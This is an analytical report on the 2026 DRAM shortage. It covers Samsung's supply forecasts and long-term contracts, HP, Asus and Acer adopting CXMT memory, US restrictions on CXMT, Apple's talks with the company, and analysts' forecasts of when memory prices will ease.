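Samsung knows more about its own supply than any outside forecaster, including which factories it is building, when their equipment should arrive and how many wafers its existing lines can process. If a new plant takes more than three years to build and bring into production, one started after mid-2025 could add little supply by mid-2028. The supply part of the forecast doesn't depend on the future of AI.

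How long the shortage lasts depends partly on Samsung's own decisions. Kim promised "disciplined supply management", which meant building factory space first and installing machines later as demand required. This protects Samsung from another glut like the one in 2022–2023, but it also lets the company slow supply growth if prices begin to fall. Capital spending did rise in the second quarter, by 5.5 trillion won from the previous quarter to 16.8 trillion. Nearly all of it was for the chip division, though this included factories that make chips for other companies.

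Samsung is a less reliable source about demand. It sees its customers' orders and their forecasts for several years ahead, but worried customers can inflate both. Kim's account suggests that Samsung could also count the same chips three times. An AI developer might request memory from Samsung and also rent computing from a neocloud, which would request the same memory, as would the manufacturer of the neocloud's servers.

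Prepayments help separate serious orders from speculative ones, since few companies would pay a large deposit for memory they don't expect to use. The contracts with the largest data-centre companies are therefore better evidence of future demand than the long list of firms asking for more. But customers signed those contracts based on what they believed at the time. If AI revenue disappoints, they may try to renegotiate, and Samsung would have to choose between enforcing its terms and keeping their goodwill.

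Samsung also benefits when customers expect scarcity. A phone maker that believes memory will be plentiful in 2028 has little reason to pay a deposit in 2026 or accept a price floor until 2031. Kim was asking companies for these commitments when he gave his forecast.

He was also speaking to nervous investors. Kyal (2026) wrote for S&P Global that Samsung's second-quarter revenue, earnings and free cash flow had beaten analysts' average forecasts. But Samsung's shares, which had been up by as much as 8.4% on the day of the call, closed 0.7% lower. Kim Seok-hwan, an analyst at Mirae Asset Securities, told Reuters that investors doubted how long such high margins could last. Son In-joon of Eugene Securities similarly said that investors were looking past short-term earnings (Fortune, 2026). Samsung's shareholders wanted to hear that the shortage would last through 2028. Morningstar still lowered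 its estimate of a Samsung share's value from 330,000 won, the figure in its *Samsung Electronics* (2026), to 310,000 won because it now expected memory prices to peak at a lower level.

The long-term contracts are consistent with Kim's forecast, although Saleem, in *Peak DRAM Prices In Sight As Samsung, SK hynix Double Down*, questions why Samsung and SK Hynix would sign them now if they expected prices to rise much further. That objection would be strong if the contracts fixed today's prices, but most let the price rise with the market, at least up to a ceiling. A five-year agreement signed in 2026 also runs until 2031, well past the shortage Kim predicted. Accepting a ceiling in 2027 in exchange for a floor in 2030 makes sense for a company that expects scarcity first and then a glut. The contracts therefore suggest that Samsung was worried about what would follow the shortage.

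SK Hynix and Micron were also acting as if the shortage would last. Saleem cited a Korean report that SK Hynix, like Samsung, had practically abandoned one-year contracts with big technology companies. Micron was already falling far short of demand in December 2025, and by August 2026 all three makers had sold their capacity through 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. In *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, Han (2026) was slightly more cautious, citing industry sources who said makers had finished much of their negotiations over 2027 supply.

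This evidence supports Kim's forecast much more strongly for 2027 than for 2028. The three companies all sell memory and profit from high prices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. Shareholders were no more reassured at SK Hynix than at Samsung, and SK Hynix's shares fell 5.6% on the day of Samsung's call.

### Did Samsung change its forecast in October?

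Samsung still expected a shortage in 2028 when it reported its third-quarter results on 29 October. Its operating profit was 107.4 trillion won (about $80.4 billion), slightly above the 105.7 trillion analysts expected, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). The chip division earned 99% of that profit, with a margin of 72%. Memory revenue rose 16% from the previous quarter, to 140.7 trillion won, a much slower increase than in the spring.

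The mobile and network businesses lost 0.6 trillion won, compared with a profit of 3.6 trillion a year earlier. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*, reports that some had feared a loss of more than a trillion won, but strong sales of folding phones and other expensive models kept it smaller. 凤凰网's *三星三季度净利增逾5倍，手机业务亏损4亿美元* (2026) attributes the whole loss to phones, although Samsung does not publish a separate profit figure for them. Televisions and home appliances lost another 0.2 trillion won. Samsung's chief financial officer, Soon-Cheol Park, expected high costs to keep hurting the device division in 2027.

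Samsung was at least as confident about 2027 as it had been in July. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, it had already sold all the HBM it planned to supply that year at the prices it wanted, and customers were asking for more. Samsung also gave a new reason for tight supply. The next generations of HBM use larger chips and need more steps to lay down their metal wiring, which will limit how much memory the same factories can produce.

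Samsung's customers and management had both noticed its bargaining power. The day after the results, Jun Young-hyun, who heads the chip division, told staff never to use the boom to make unreasonable demands of customers, according to 황 (2026) in *삼성전자 57주년⋯DS '호황 경계'·DX 'AI 혁신' 강조*. He also warned that the boom did not guarantee the company's future competitiveness.

By October, however, Samsung had changed the basis for its 2028 forecast. In July, Kim relied on customers' requests and factory construction times. In October, Samsung again mentioned construction times but attributed its view of 2028 to the combined opinions of market research firms. At least one of these firms has since become less optimistic about prices. In November, TrendForce cut its forecast for 2027 memory revenue and reported that some cloud providers had reduced their orders for server memory, although others quickly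 took up the supply, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that TrendForce expected contract prices to fall in 2028. Memory could still be scarce while prices fall from such a high level, but that would be much easier for device makers than another year like 2026.

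## Why did HP, Asus and Acer start using Chinese memory, and how much can it help?

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were promising more of their output to cloud providers in 2026, so PC makers began looking for other suppliers. On 4 August, Nikkei Asia reported that HP, Asus and Acer had started using small amounts of DRAM from China's CXMT in a few budget laptops for markets outside the United States. This gave them a backup supplier, but it did very little to ease the shortage and did not make memory cheaper.

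### What did Nikkei report?

Nikkei's unnamed sources said that several leading PC makers had finished testing CXMT's chips around the middle of the year and had since put them in a limited number of laptops, according to TechNode's *Sources say HP, Asus, and Acer begin adopting CXMT memory chips* (2026). None of the accounts of the story names a laptop model or gives Nikkei's count. TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus* mentions "a few thousand" laptops in Europe and Asia, but this figure comes from TechRadar's own commentary and seems to be an illustration.

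None of the three companies confirmed the report. Acer would not identify its suppliers and said it kept in close contact with several manufacturers to make its supply more resilient. HP declined to comment, and Asus did not respond.

Still, the report fits Nikkei's earlier account of HP's plans. In February, Deccan Chronicle's *HP, Dell, Acer and Asus Mull Using Chinese Memory Chips* relayed that HP would watch the market until about mid-2026. If DRAM was still scarce and getting more expensive by then, HP would probably buy from CXMT for the first time, for markets outside the United States.

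The PC makers bought so little Chinese memory partly because they feared how the established suppliers would react. An executive at one PC company told Nikkei that the three large makers held more than 90% of the market (their share was 87% by the third quarter) and added, "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment." A laptop brand that gets most of its memory from Samsung does not want to lose its priority for deliveries. No account of the story mentions an actual threat from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, but a customer short of memory may be cautious without one.

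CXMT also had little to sell them, because it reserved most of its capacity for Huawei and other Chinese customers. PC makers could not book its chips beyond the current quarter. These limits probably reduced their purchases at least as much as the fear of upsetting Samsung did. CXMT's DRAM cost no less than Samsung's, so the PC makers were not buying it to save money. A supply-chain manager who works with HP and Asus said the two companies did not want to neglect a potentially important source while the market was so tight.

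### Why does approving a new supplier take months?

CXMT's DDR5 follows the same published standard as Samsung's, but it may still not work reliably in a particular laptop. PC makers therefore put each new supplier's chips through a process called qualification, which TechRadar says includes signal-integrity tests, thermal work and platform validation.

Signal-integrity tests check whether data arrives cleanly. DDR5 sends billions of bits a second along each wire, and small differences between circuit boards can distort the signal enough that the processor misreads it. Thermal tests matter because a DRAM cell loses its charge faster when it is hot, so a chip that works well in a roomy desktop might lose data inside a thin laptop.

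Platform validation tests the memory with the processors, circuit boards and start-up software that the PC maker plans to use. Engineers also put the machines to sleep and wake them repeatedly, since some faults appear only then. If they find a problem, either the memory maker changes the chip or the PC maker changes its software, and the engineers have to repeat some of the tests.

Rare faults take the longest to find. Suppose a memory fault crashes one laptop in 1,000 each month. A company that tests 100 laptops for a month has about a 10% chance of seeing it, but a million customers would see about 1,000 crashes a month. Engineers can speed up the search by running the machines hot or at unusual voltages, but they still need many machines and a lot of time.

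HP had started qualifying CXMT's memory by February, so if it finished around the middle of the year, the work took at least about four months, even though HP had halved its usual approval time. heise online's *Memory crisis* reported that Dell and Acer were also qualifying CXMT's memory in February, but Deccan Chronicle described Acer only as open to using Chinese chips if its contract manufacturers bought them.

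Qualification does not oblige a company to buy anything, as Taiwan News noted about Dell. Its main benefit is that a PC maker that has already approved CXMT's chips for a laptop can order more of them quickly if supply improves.

### Where did CXMT come from?

CXMT's founder, Zhu Yiming, studied physics at Tsinghua University in Beijing and electrical engineering in New York State, then worked in Silicon Valley. He returned to China in 2005 with $100,000 in seed money and founded the chip designer GigaDevice, according to SemiAnalysis. GigaDevice became a large supplier of NOR flash, a type of memory that stores a device's basic code. But that market is small, and Zhu wanted to make DRAM.

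A DRAM maker needs its own factories, which cost far more than a chip design company can normally raise. CXMT began building its first factory in 2017, and its plants are centred on the eastern Chinese city of Hefei, according to Converge Digest. Its early products were DDR4 and the equivalent memory for phones.

Much of the money came from the state. Baptista's *What is CXMT and how did it become China's DRAM champion?* reports, citing the company's prospectus, that state-owned shareholders held 36.29% of CXMT before it went public. They included local-government investors and a national semiconductor fund known as the Big Fund.

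CXMT had less than 1% of world DRAM revenue in 2023 and reached 10% for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint estimates in Financial News' *China's CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (2026). Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) quotes similar figures from the prospectus, with a rise from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the first quarter of 2026. Baptista's figure of 7.7% for 2025 is hard to reconcile with these as a full-year share, so it may cover only the end of the year.

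The shortage made CXMT very profitable. Its revenue was 50.8 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 61.8 billion yuan in all of 2025. It earned 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, after a loss of 2.3 billion a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was nearly twice its revenue for all of 2025.

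CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July, eight days before the Nikkei report. It had first planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan, but by mid-July it expected at least 57.9 billion ($8.6 billion). The shares rose 466% on the first day (Chan, 2026). By the end of that week CXMT was worth 3.54 trillion yuan ($523 billion), more than any other company on a mainland Chinese exchange (Ang, 2026, *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready*).

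### How far behind is its technology?

CXMT sells memory that meets current standards but makes it with older equipment. Chipmakers print circuits on wafers with light, and a shorter wavelength can print finer detail. CXMT's three larger rivals use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines from the Dutch company ASML. CXMT has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which often need several exposures to print what EUV can print in one.

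Rolf Bulk, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, estimates that CXMT is two to three generations behind in chip performance and spends 20–30% more to make each bit, Ang reported. MacRumors' *Apple's Bid to Use Chinese Chipmaker as Leverage Backfires* (2026) cites a similar estimate from a cost analysis, that CXMT must process about 30% more wafers for the same output.

The owner of a budget laptop would hardly notice this. If two 16 GB modules run at the same rated speed, the laptop can do the same work with either. CXMT's phone memory has also advanced quickly. In September, China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) reported that a flagship smartphone was using CXMT's LPDDR6, the generation after LPDDR5X. China Daily is a state newspaper, so its claim that CXMT is close to the leading memory makers calls for some caution.

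The gap is wider in HBM. Five sources told Reuters for an investigation published on 24 July that CXMT had produced HBM but was two generations, or several years, behind. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making it in volume by late November.

### What do the US rules forbid?

Companies can legally sell laptops with CXMT memory to American shoppers, at least under the rules that US officials and lawmakers usually cite against CXMT. These rules mostly restrict purchases by CXMT and by the federal government.

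| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves legal | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on equipment | Sales of EUV machines and some other advanced tools to China | Buying CXMT's chips | In force, and Congress was debating tighter limits in July |
| Entity List | Supplying US technology to listed companies without a licence | Buying standard chips from them | Officials had approved adding CXMT but had not done so by July |
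| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies (Section 1260H) | Defense Department contracts with listed companies, through a separate law | Ordinary commercial business | CXMT on the list published in June |
| Federal purchasing ban (Section 5949) | Federal agencies buying products that contain CXMT's chips | Sales to everyone else | Takes effect on 23 December 2027 |

The EUV restriction comes partly from the Netherlands, which has withheld export licences for sales to China since 2019. The United States has pressed the Dutch government to restrict DUV machines as well. Ray Wang, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that further limits on this equipment would be the biggest challenge for Chinese memory makers.

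CXMT was on the Pentagon's 2025 list but missing from a version that the Pentagon published in February 2026 and soon withdrew, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military*. The Department of Defense (2026) listed CXMT again in a June notice. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that Section 1260H itself only requires the government to publish the names. But since 30 June, a related law has restricted defence purchasing from companies on the list, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026).

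The federal purchasing ban is the rule most likely to affect a laptop maker. In February the FAR Council (2026), which writes the government's purchasing rules, proposed regulations to carry out part of the ban. They cover both CXMT chips and finished products that contain them, according to *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. There are limited exceptions (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). The proposal was open for comment until 20 April, but Congress had already set the 2027 date in the law.

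None of this required HP to keep CXMT memory out of American shops in August 2026. It probably did so because it also sells computers to federal agencies. If only some machines of a given model contained CXMT memory, HP would have to track which ones did before it could sell that model to the government after the ban begins. Keeping the chips out of all its US models avoids that work.

It also avoids a political dispute. Apple faced one even though it was reportedly considering CXMT memory only for devices sold in China.

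### Did Apple's talks with CXMT collapse?

Several outlets reported in early August that Apple's attempt to buy from CXMT had failed, but according to later reports Apple was still trying. It seems more accurate to say that the two companies had not agreed on a price.

Bloomberg reported around 1 July that Apple was in talks to buy memory chips from CXMT and from YMTC, a Chinese maker of NAND flash, according to MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Buy Memory Chips From Chinese Makers* (2026). Zafar (2026) had already raised doubts that CXMT could supply Apple, reporting on 29 June in *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse* that Chinese phone makers would have priority for CXMT's output even if the US government gave Apple an exemption.

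On 6 August, MacRumors relayed a DigiTimes report, based on South Korean and Chinese trade press, that CXMT had refused Apple's request for a lower price on LPDDR5X. CXMT wanted at least as much as Samsung and SK Hynix charged, and it could turn Apple down because Huawei and Xiaomi had taken most of its output under long-term, high-price contracts. TweakTown's *Chinese CXMT rejects Apple, leaving the company scrambling for DRAM* said the deal had "fallen apart". TechNode's *Apple's Talks with China's CXMT Hit a Price Hurdle* (2026) reported only that the two companies had hit a hurdle over price and had no agreement.

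MacRumors also repeated the argument that CXMT's production costs were too high for it to offer a discount. This is hard to believe, because those costs were only about a tenth of its sales in the third quarter. If they were 25% higher than Samsung's, the difference was only about $2 for every $100 of memory CXMT sold. CXMT could have given Apple 10% off and still made a very large profit, but it had no reason to when other customers would pay full price.

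Three days after these stories, The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple was testing CXMT's chips in iPhones and MacBooks and had held early talks about using them in devices sold in China. *Apple tests CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks amid shortage* (2026), a Fox Business article carried by ChinaTechNews, relayed the details. Apple hoped for White House approval. The rules let it buy standard parts from CXMT but not order chips built to its own specifications, so it might have to redesign some products for the Chinese market. That would be especially awkward for the iPhone 18 Pro, because its memory supplier must work closely with Apple's chip designers.

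Apple's request was still under consideration on 26 August, when Yang (2026) wrote in *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full* that CXMT might lack the capacity even if Apple got permission. On 8 September, TechSpot's *Apple is reportedly exploring a Chinese memory supplier, and it's politically loaded* (2026) described Apple as exploring the idea, although customers had reportedly booked CXMT's output through 2027.

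All these accounts rely on unnamed sources. The Journal cited people familiar with the matter, while most English-language readers got the collapse story third- or fourth-hand. Both could be accurate about the price dispute, since companies often keep testing a product while arguing over its price. None of the reports mentions a signed supply agreement.

### Who else was buying from CXMT?

Dell was the other big American PC brand testing CXMT's memory in February. Taiwan News reported that Dell saw CXMT as a potential "lifesaver" for the consumer electronics market, but the August accounts did not name Dell as a user of the chips. In July, many component makers also began checking that their products worked with Chinese memory, according to PC Gamer's *Chinese RAM is reportedly landing in laptops from HP, Asus and Acer*. That makes it easier for smaller brands and people who build their own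 PCs to use it.

A rumour that Google might buy memory from CXMT was less well supported. It came from an account on X, and the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo responded that Google had no concrete plan to do so, according to Saleem in *A Seasoned Analyst Torpedoes Google-CXMT Memory Deal Rumor*.

CXMT's large known customers were Chinese. Reuters reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed a five-year agreement in July worth more than $7 billion, and that the internet company Tencent signed one in June worth over $3 billion. Three people told Reuters that Chinese authorities had asked CXMT and YMTC to put domestic companies first, and two said that state-owned companies faced restrictions on buying foreign memory.

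Even these customers had little bargaining power. Huawei asked CXMT for relief from its price increases but got none. Two people said that in June CXMT ordered engineers from SiCarrier, an equipment company with close ties to Huawei, to leave one of its development sites. Several Chinese companies complained to the government that CXMT's and YMTC's high prices were delaying their product launches. CXMT was asking more for a 64 GB server module than Samsung, which charged about $1,240.

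These companies were paying more for Chinese memory than foreign buyers might expect, which suggests that HP, Asus and Acer were unlikely to get it cheaply.

### How much could CXMT relieve the shortage?

CXMT makes enough DRAM to matter to the laptop market, but most of it goes elsewhere. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17.5 billion. At Counterpoint's average price for all DRAM, that would equal about 1.15 billion gigabytes, or 16 GB for each of 72 million PCs. PC makers worldwide shipped 62.7 million PCs that quarter. The gigabyte estimate is rough because CXMT's average price may differ from Counterpoint's.

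If CXMT sold 5% of that output to foreign laptop brands, the memory would be enough for about 3.6 million laptops with 16 GB each, or 6% of the quarter's PCs. That would significantly help the companies that got it, but the reported purchases seem much smaller.

Buying from CXMT would not ease the worldwide shortage, though, because its factories were running at close to full capacity. Each chip sold to HP was one that a Chinese phone maker or server company could not have, and that company would then try to buy from Samsung or SK Hynix.

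By the same reasoning, CXMT can help foreign brands without selling to them. When Xiaomi buys a gigabyte from CXMT, it needs one less from Samsung, and Samsung can sell that gigabyte to someone else. So higher output at CXMT would help foreign laptop makers even if every extra chip stayed in China, unless Chinese demand rose by as much.

How much Chinese memory can help therefore depends largely on how quickly CXMT can expand. It is building plants in Shanghai and Hefei and discussing a third site. Together, the three sites would more than double its capacity to over 600,000 wafers a month, according to Reuters. New plants could let it serve both Chinese and overseas customers as early as 2027. One source said CXMT would overtake Micron in capacity by 2030 if all went well.

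If CXMT now makes 9% of the world's DRAM, in line with its share of revenue, and doubles its output over three years, it would add about 3% of present world supply each year. That is more than the 1–2% shortfall TrendForce estimated for 2026, so it could make a noticeable difference. But demand is growing too, and Samsung expected the gap to widen in 2027.

CXMT aims to supply 30% of the DRAM market by 2030 and was planning a sixth large factory, according to Shilov (2026) in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*. Even if its rivals did not expand, doubling its output would raise its share only from 9% to about 17%, and reaching 30% would take more than four times its current output. Finer manufacturing processes could make up some of the difference by fitting more memory on each wafer, but CXMT needs advanced equipment for that.

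Data centres in China will also take some of the new supply. ByteDance's agreement looks manageable at about $1.4 billion a year, roughly 2% of CXMT's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But in September *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26, accelerates server memory* (Li, 2026) reported that CXMT was moving further into server memory, and *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) described its plans for HBM. If CXMT succeeds in making HBM in volume, it may have less memory to offer PC makers, because HBM takes up so much wafer area.

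In October, Patrizio (2026) reported in *New memory player CXMT begins mass production of DRAM platform* that CXMT had begun mass production on a new DRAM platform, which could ease supply. However, CXMT expected the market to stay tight until the end of 2026.

### Should device makers buy from it?

Buying CXMT's chips makes the most commercial sense for a company that cannot get enough memory elsewhere, and can be worthwhile even at Samsung's price. Having another approved supplier also gives the buyer more choice in later negotiations. Kong Tuan Yuen, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, told Fortune that most global companies would use CXMT as a secondary source and keep suppliers in several places.

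In a letter to Tim Cook dated 29 July, seven US senators urged Apple to drop any plan to use memory from CXMT or YMTC (Senator Schumer's office, 2026). They argued that a restriction to devices sold in China would not last, because once Apple had qualified the chips, it could easily use them in other markets. They also said other companies would take Apple's approval as a signal to buy.

The senators' security argument relied mainly on the Pentagon's designation of CXMT as a Chinese military company, which CXMT disputes. Sobolik, of the Hudson Institute think tank, also supported returning CXMT to the list. In their letter, the senators asked what data the memory could collect, but gave no evidence that CXMT had tampered with any chips. A DRAM chip has no internet connection of its own, so using one to spy on a laptop's owner would be difficult. The concern that sales help a company linked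 to the military is more plausible and doesn't depend on hidden functions in the chips.

The senators also objected to state support, arguing that China had used subsidies in steel, batteries and shipbuilding to push prices down and drive competitors out of business. In 2026, however, CXMT was charging as much as its rivals or more. The argument could become more relevant if its new factories open when demand is weak, because a company with state shareholders may be able to sell at a loss for longer than Micron can.

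The most convincing objection to buying Chinese memory is the risk of depending on it, and the shortage provides some evidence for this. Chinese authorities had reportedly asked CXMT to serve domestic customers first, and foreign PC makers could book its chips for only one quarter at a time. A company that relied on CXMT could lose its supply when memory was hardest to find. The United States could also disrupt that supply by adding CXMT to the Entity List. Apple considered using YMTC's storage chips in iPhones until the US government put YMTC on that list in 2022, according to KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*.

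Some of CXMT's critics have an interest in the outcome. Micron, a competitor, has lobbied Congress for tighter restrictions. In their letter, the senators mention workers building memory plants in Indiana, Idaho, New York and Virginia, and four of the seven signers represent Indiana, Idaho and New York. Apple has an interest too, since it asked for assurances that the government would not put CXMT on the Entity List.

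A laptop brand's risk depends mostly on how much memory it buys from CXMT. HP could replace CXMT's memory in a few budget models fairly easily, but replacing it in half of its laptops during another shortage would be much harder.

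## When is the shortage expected to ease?

Most forecasts from November 2026 had DRAM prices levelling off in the second half of 2027 and falling in 2028. "Easing" can mean three different things, which headlines often treat as one but which may happen a year or more apart. Prices can rise more slowly, as they had since the spring of 2026, though a laptop maker still pays more each time it renews a contract. Prices can fall, though the laptop maker may still pay several times what it paid in 2025. Or supply can meet demand, so that any company willing to pay the going price can buy as much memory as it wants.

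### How much further will DRAM prices rise?

EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported the quarterly price forecasts for conventional DRAM that TrendForce gave at an event in Seoul on 18 November. The last column of the table applies these forecasts to memory that costs $100 in the fourth quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Forecast change from the previous quarter | Price of the same memory |
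|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | $100 |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | $105–110 |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | $108–119 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | $108–125 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | $108–131 |

Prices at the end of 2027 would therefore be about 8–31% higher than at the end of 2026. A week later, TrendForce thought prices might stay flat throughout the second half of 2027, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). That would narrow the range to 8–19%. EconoTimes reported that Counterpoint also expected smaller increases through the first quarter and stable prices from around the middle of the year.

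The average price for the year rises by more than this, because memory was much cheaper in early 2026. Using the midpoint of each of TrendForce's forecasts for 2026 and 2027, we estimate that the average contract price would be about 45% higher in 2027 than in 2026. Goldman Sachs expected a rise of 32%, according to *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026). A company that buys the same amount of memory every month would pay much more in 2027 than in 2026, even if prices stopped rising in June.

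Storage should get cheaper sooner than RAM. 金融界 reported that TrendForce expected NAND flash prices to hold steady or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to keep falling from the second quarter. NAND supply could grow by 25–30% that year, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). PC makers are also fitting smaller drives, which reduces demand.

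In a laptop, rising DRAM prices and falling NAND prices would partly cancel out. Suppose the maker pays $150 for DRAM and $75 for NAND storage at the end of 2026. If DRAM prices rise by 19% over the following year and NAND prices fall by 20%, the DRAM will cost $28.50 more and the storage $15 less, a net increase of $13.50.

### When might prices fall?

TrendForce set out two scenarios on 27 November, which are described in すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). In the main scenario, memory makers keep adding supply while growth in server shipments slows in 2028, and contract prices for all types of DRAM start to fall in the first quarter of that year. In the scenario that is pessimistic for memory makers, server manufacturers cut their purchases further, companies throughout the supply chain run down their stocks, and conventional DRAM prices start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027.

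This was a marked change from July, when TrendForce expected prices to keep rising through 2027. One reason was that some Chinese cloud providers had cut the server DRAM they planned to buy for 2027 outside their long-term agreements. North American providers quickly took up that supply, so DRAM makers lost little. Chinese providers also scaled back their orders for data-centre drives because they worried that they would not get enough GPUs, but extra American orders did not fill that gap.

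The other reason was uncertainty about data centres. According to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), buyers were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 because American policy might affect how fast data centres are built, and Nvidia might change how it finances neoclouds, the companies that rent out AI computing. すまほん!! adds that new US rules limit advanced AI chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Data centres that cannot get those chips do not need the memory used with them.

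Goldman Sachs also expected conventional DRAM prices to fall in 2028, and changed its forecast for that year from a 5% decline to a 19% decline. *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들* (김, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley warned of lower profits from 2028 as new plants begin operating in late 2027.

TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* reported that Jeff Pu of GF Securities thinks memory prices will most likely halve, from a 2027 peak of $16 per gigabyte to $8 in 2028, and could fall by 75% in the best case for buyers. Halving the price would save a laptop maker $128 on a machine with 16 GB. But Pu's peak is only slightly above the $15.20 per gigabyte that Counterpoint estimated as the average for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026. Pu either expects much smaller increases than TrendForce or is measuring a cheaper mix of products.

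| Forecaster | Prices level off | Prices fall | Supply and demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, main scenario | Second half of 2027 | From Q1 2028 | Tight through 2027, easing in 2028 |
| TrendForce, pessimistic scenario | – | From Q4 2027 | Buyers run down stocks |
| Counterpoint | Around mid-2027 | – | – |
| Goldman Sachs | – | 19% lower in 2028 | 5.1% short in 2027, 1.2% short in 2028 |
| GF Securities, main scenario | Peak in 2027 | 50% lower in 2028 | – |
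| Samsung | – | – | Short through 2028 |
| Micron | – | – | Tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 |

Goldman forecasts that prices will fall while a small shortage remains, even though prices soared in 2026 with a gap that TrendForce estimated at only 1–2%. Prices can fall during a shortage because a shortage raises them only until enough buyers drop out. If supply then grows faster than demand, sellers have to cut prices to bring some of those buyers back, even while others still can't get everything they want.

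TrendForce and Samsung disagree less than some coverage suggested. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts the two, but TrendForce expects prices to start falling less than a year before Samsung expects the shortage to end, so both could be right.

### Is $1.15 trillion of DRAM revenue still plausible?

In November, TrendForce cut its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.153 trillion, 69% more than in 2026, 凤凰网 reported. It forecast NAND revenue of $419.3 billion, up 29%. The DRAM forecast implies revenue of about $682 billion in 2026. DRAM revenue was about $444 billion in the first three quarters, so it would have to be about $238 billion in the fourth.

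If quarterly revenue stayed at $238 billion throughout 2027, the year's total would be about $950 billion, 40% more than in 2026. Much of the forecast 69% increase therefore comes from growth that will have happened before 2027 begins. The rest requires only modest price increases and more shipments.

The forecasts for all memory, in billions of dollars, show how quickly expectations changed. The figure from the bank UBS is reported in *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply* (Zafar, 2026), and the technology research firm Gartner (2026) published its own in August.

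| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, before May 2026 | 551.6 | 842.7 |
| TrendForce, May | 889.3 | more than 1,280 |
| UBS, July | 992 | – |
| Gartner, August | 837.3 | 1,075.5 |
| TrendForce, November | about 1,007 (calculated) | about 1,572 |

TrendForce's "reduced" forecast for 2027 is about 23% higher than the one it gave in May. It must have raised its figure again during the summer or autumn and then reversed part of the increase.

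The November figures are harder to reconcile with TrendForce's August estimate that memory would make up 68% of cloud providers' capital spending in 2027, up from 47% in 2026. With total capital spending growing by 50%, reaching 68% would require their memory spending to grow by 117%. TrendForce now expects industry-wide memory revenue to grow by about 56%. If cloud providers' memory spending grew at that rate, memory would make up 49% of their capital spending.

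The true share should be higher because cloud providers pay for most HBM, directly or through the price of accelerators. Goldman expected the HBM market to grow from $60 billion in 2026 to $200 billion in 2027, according to 张. In September, 第一财经 reported that Morgan Stanley expected cloud capital spending of $1.2 trillion in 2027, with more than half going to memory.

These figures allow a rough check. At TrendForce's growth rate, cloud providers' spending of $1.2 trillion in 2027 implies $800 billion in 2026, including $376 billion for memory. If they pay for all HBM and their other memory spending grows by 45%, the same rate as the memory industry's non-HBM revenue, they would spend about $658 billion on memory in 2027, or 55% of their total spending.

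Reaching 68% would take $816 billion, more than half of the memory revenue TrendForce expects that year. Cloud providers could reach it only by taking a much larger share of memory from other buyers. The calculation mixes three firms' estimates, but a share of around 55% fits the November outlook better than 68%.

### How can small buyers get less while price growth slows?

TrendForce expected total DRAM shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter, according to Yicai, so the 30–50% drop in supply that Han's sources predicted in October probably applies only to customers without long-term agreements. Average prices can understate what those customers pay.

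Suppose a memory maker sells 70 units to cloud providers at a capped price of $10 and 30 units to smaller customers at $14. The average price is $11.20. In the next quarter, the cloud providers take 80 units, still at $10, and the smaller customers get 20 units at $17.50. The average is now $11.50, less than 3% higher, but the smaller customers are paying 25% more per unit and getting a third fewer units. A price index based on the original quantities would rise by only about 9%.

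Memory makers also have reasons to ration supply rather than keep raising prices. A laptop brand that cannot sell a $1,000 machine will not pay another 25% for its memory, so raising the price might bring in little more money. Cloud providers with five-year contracts are more valuable customers, and memory makers will probably protect their deliveries first.

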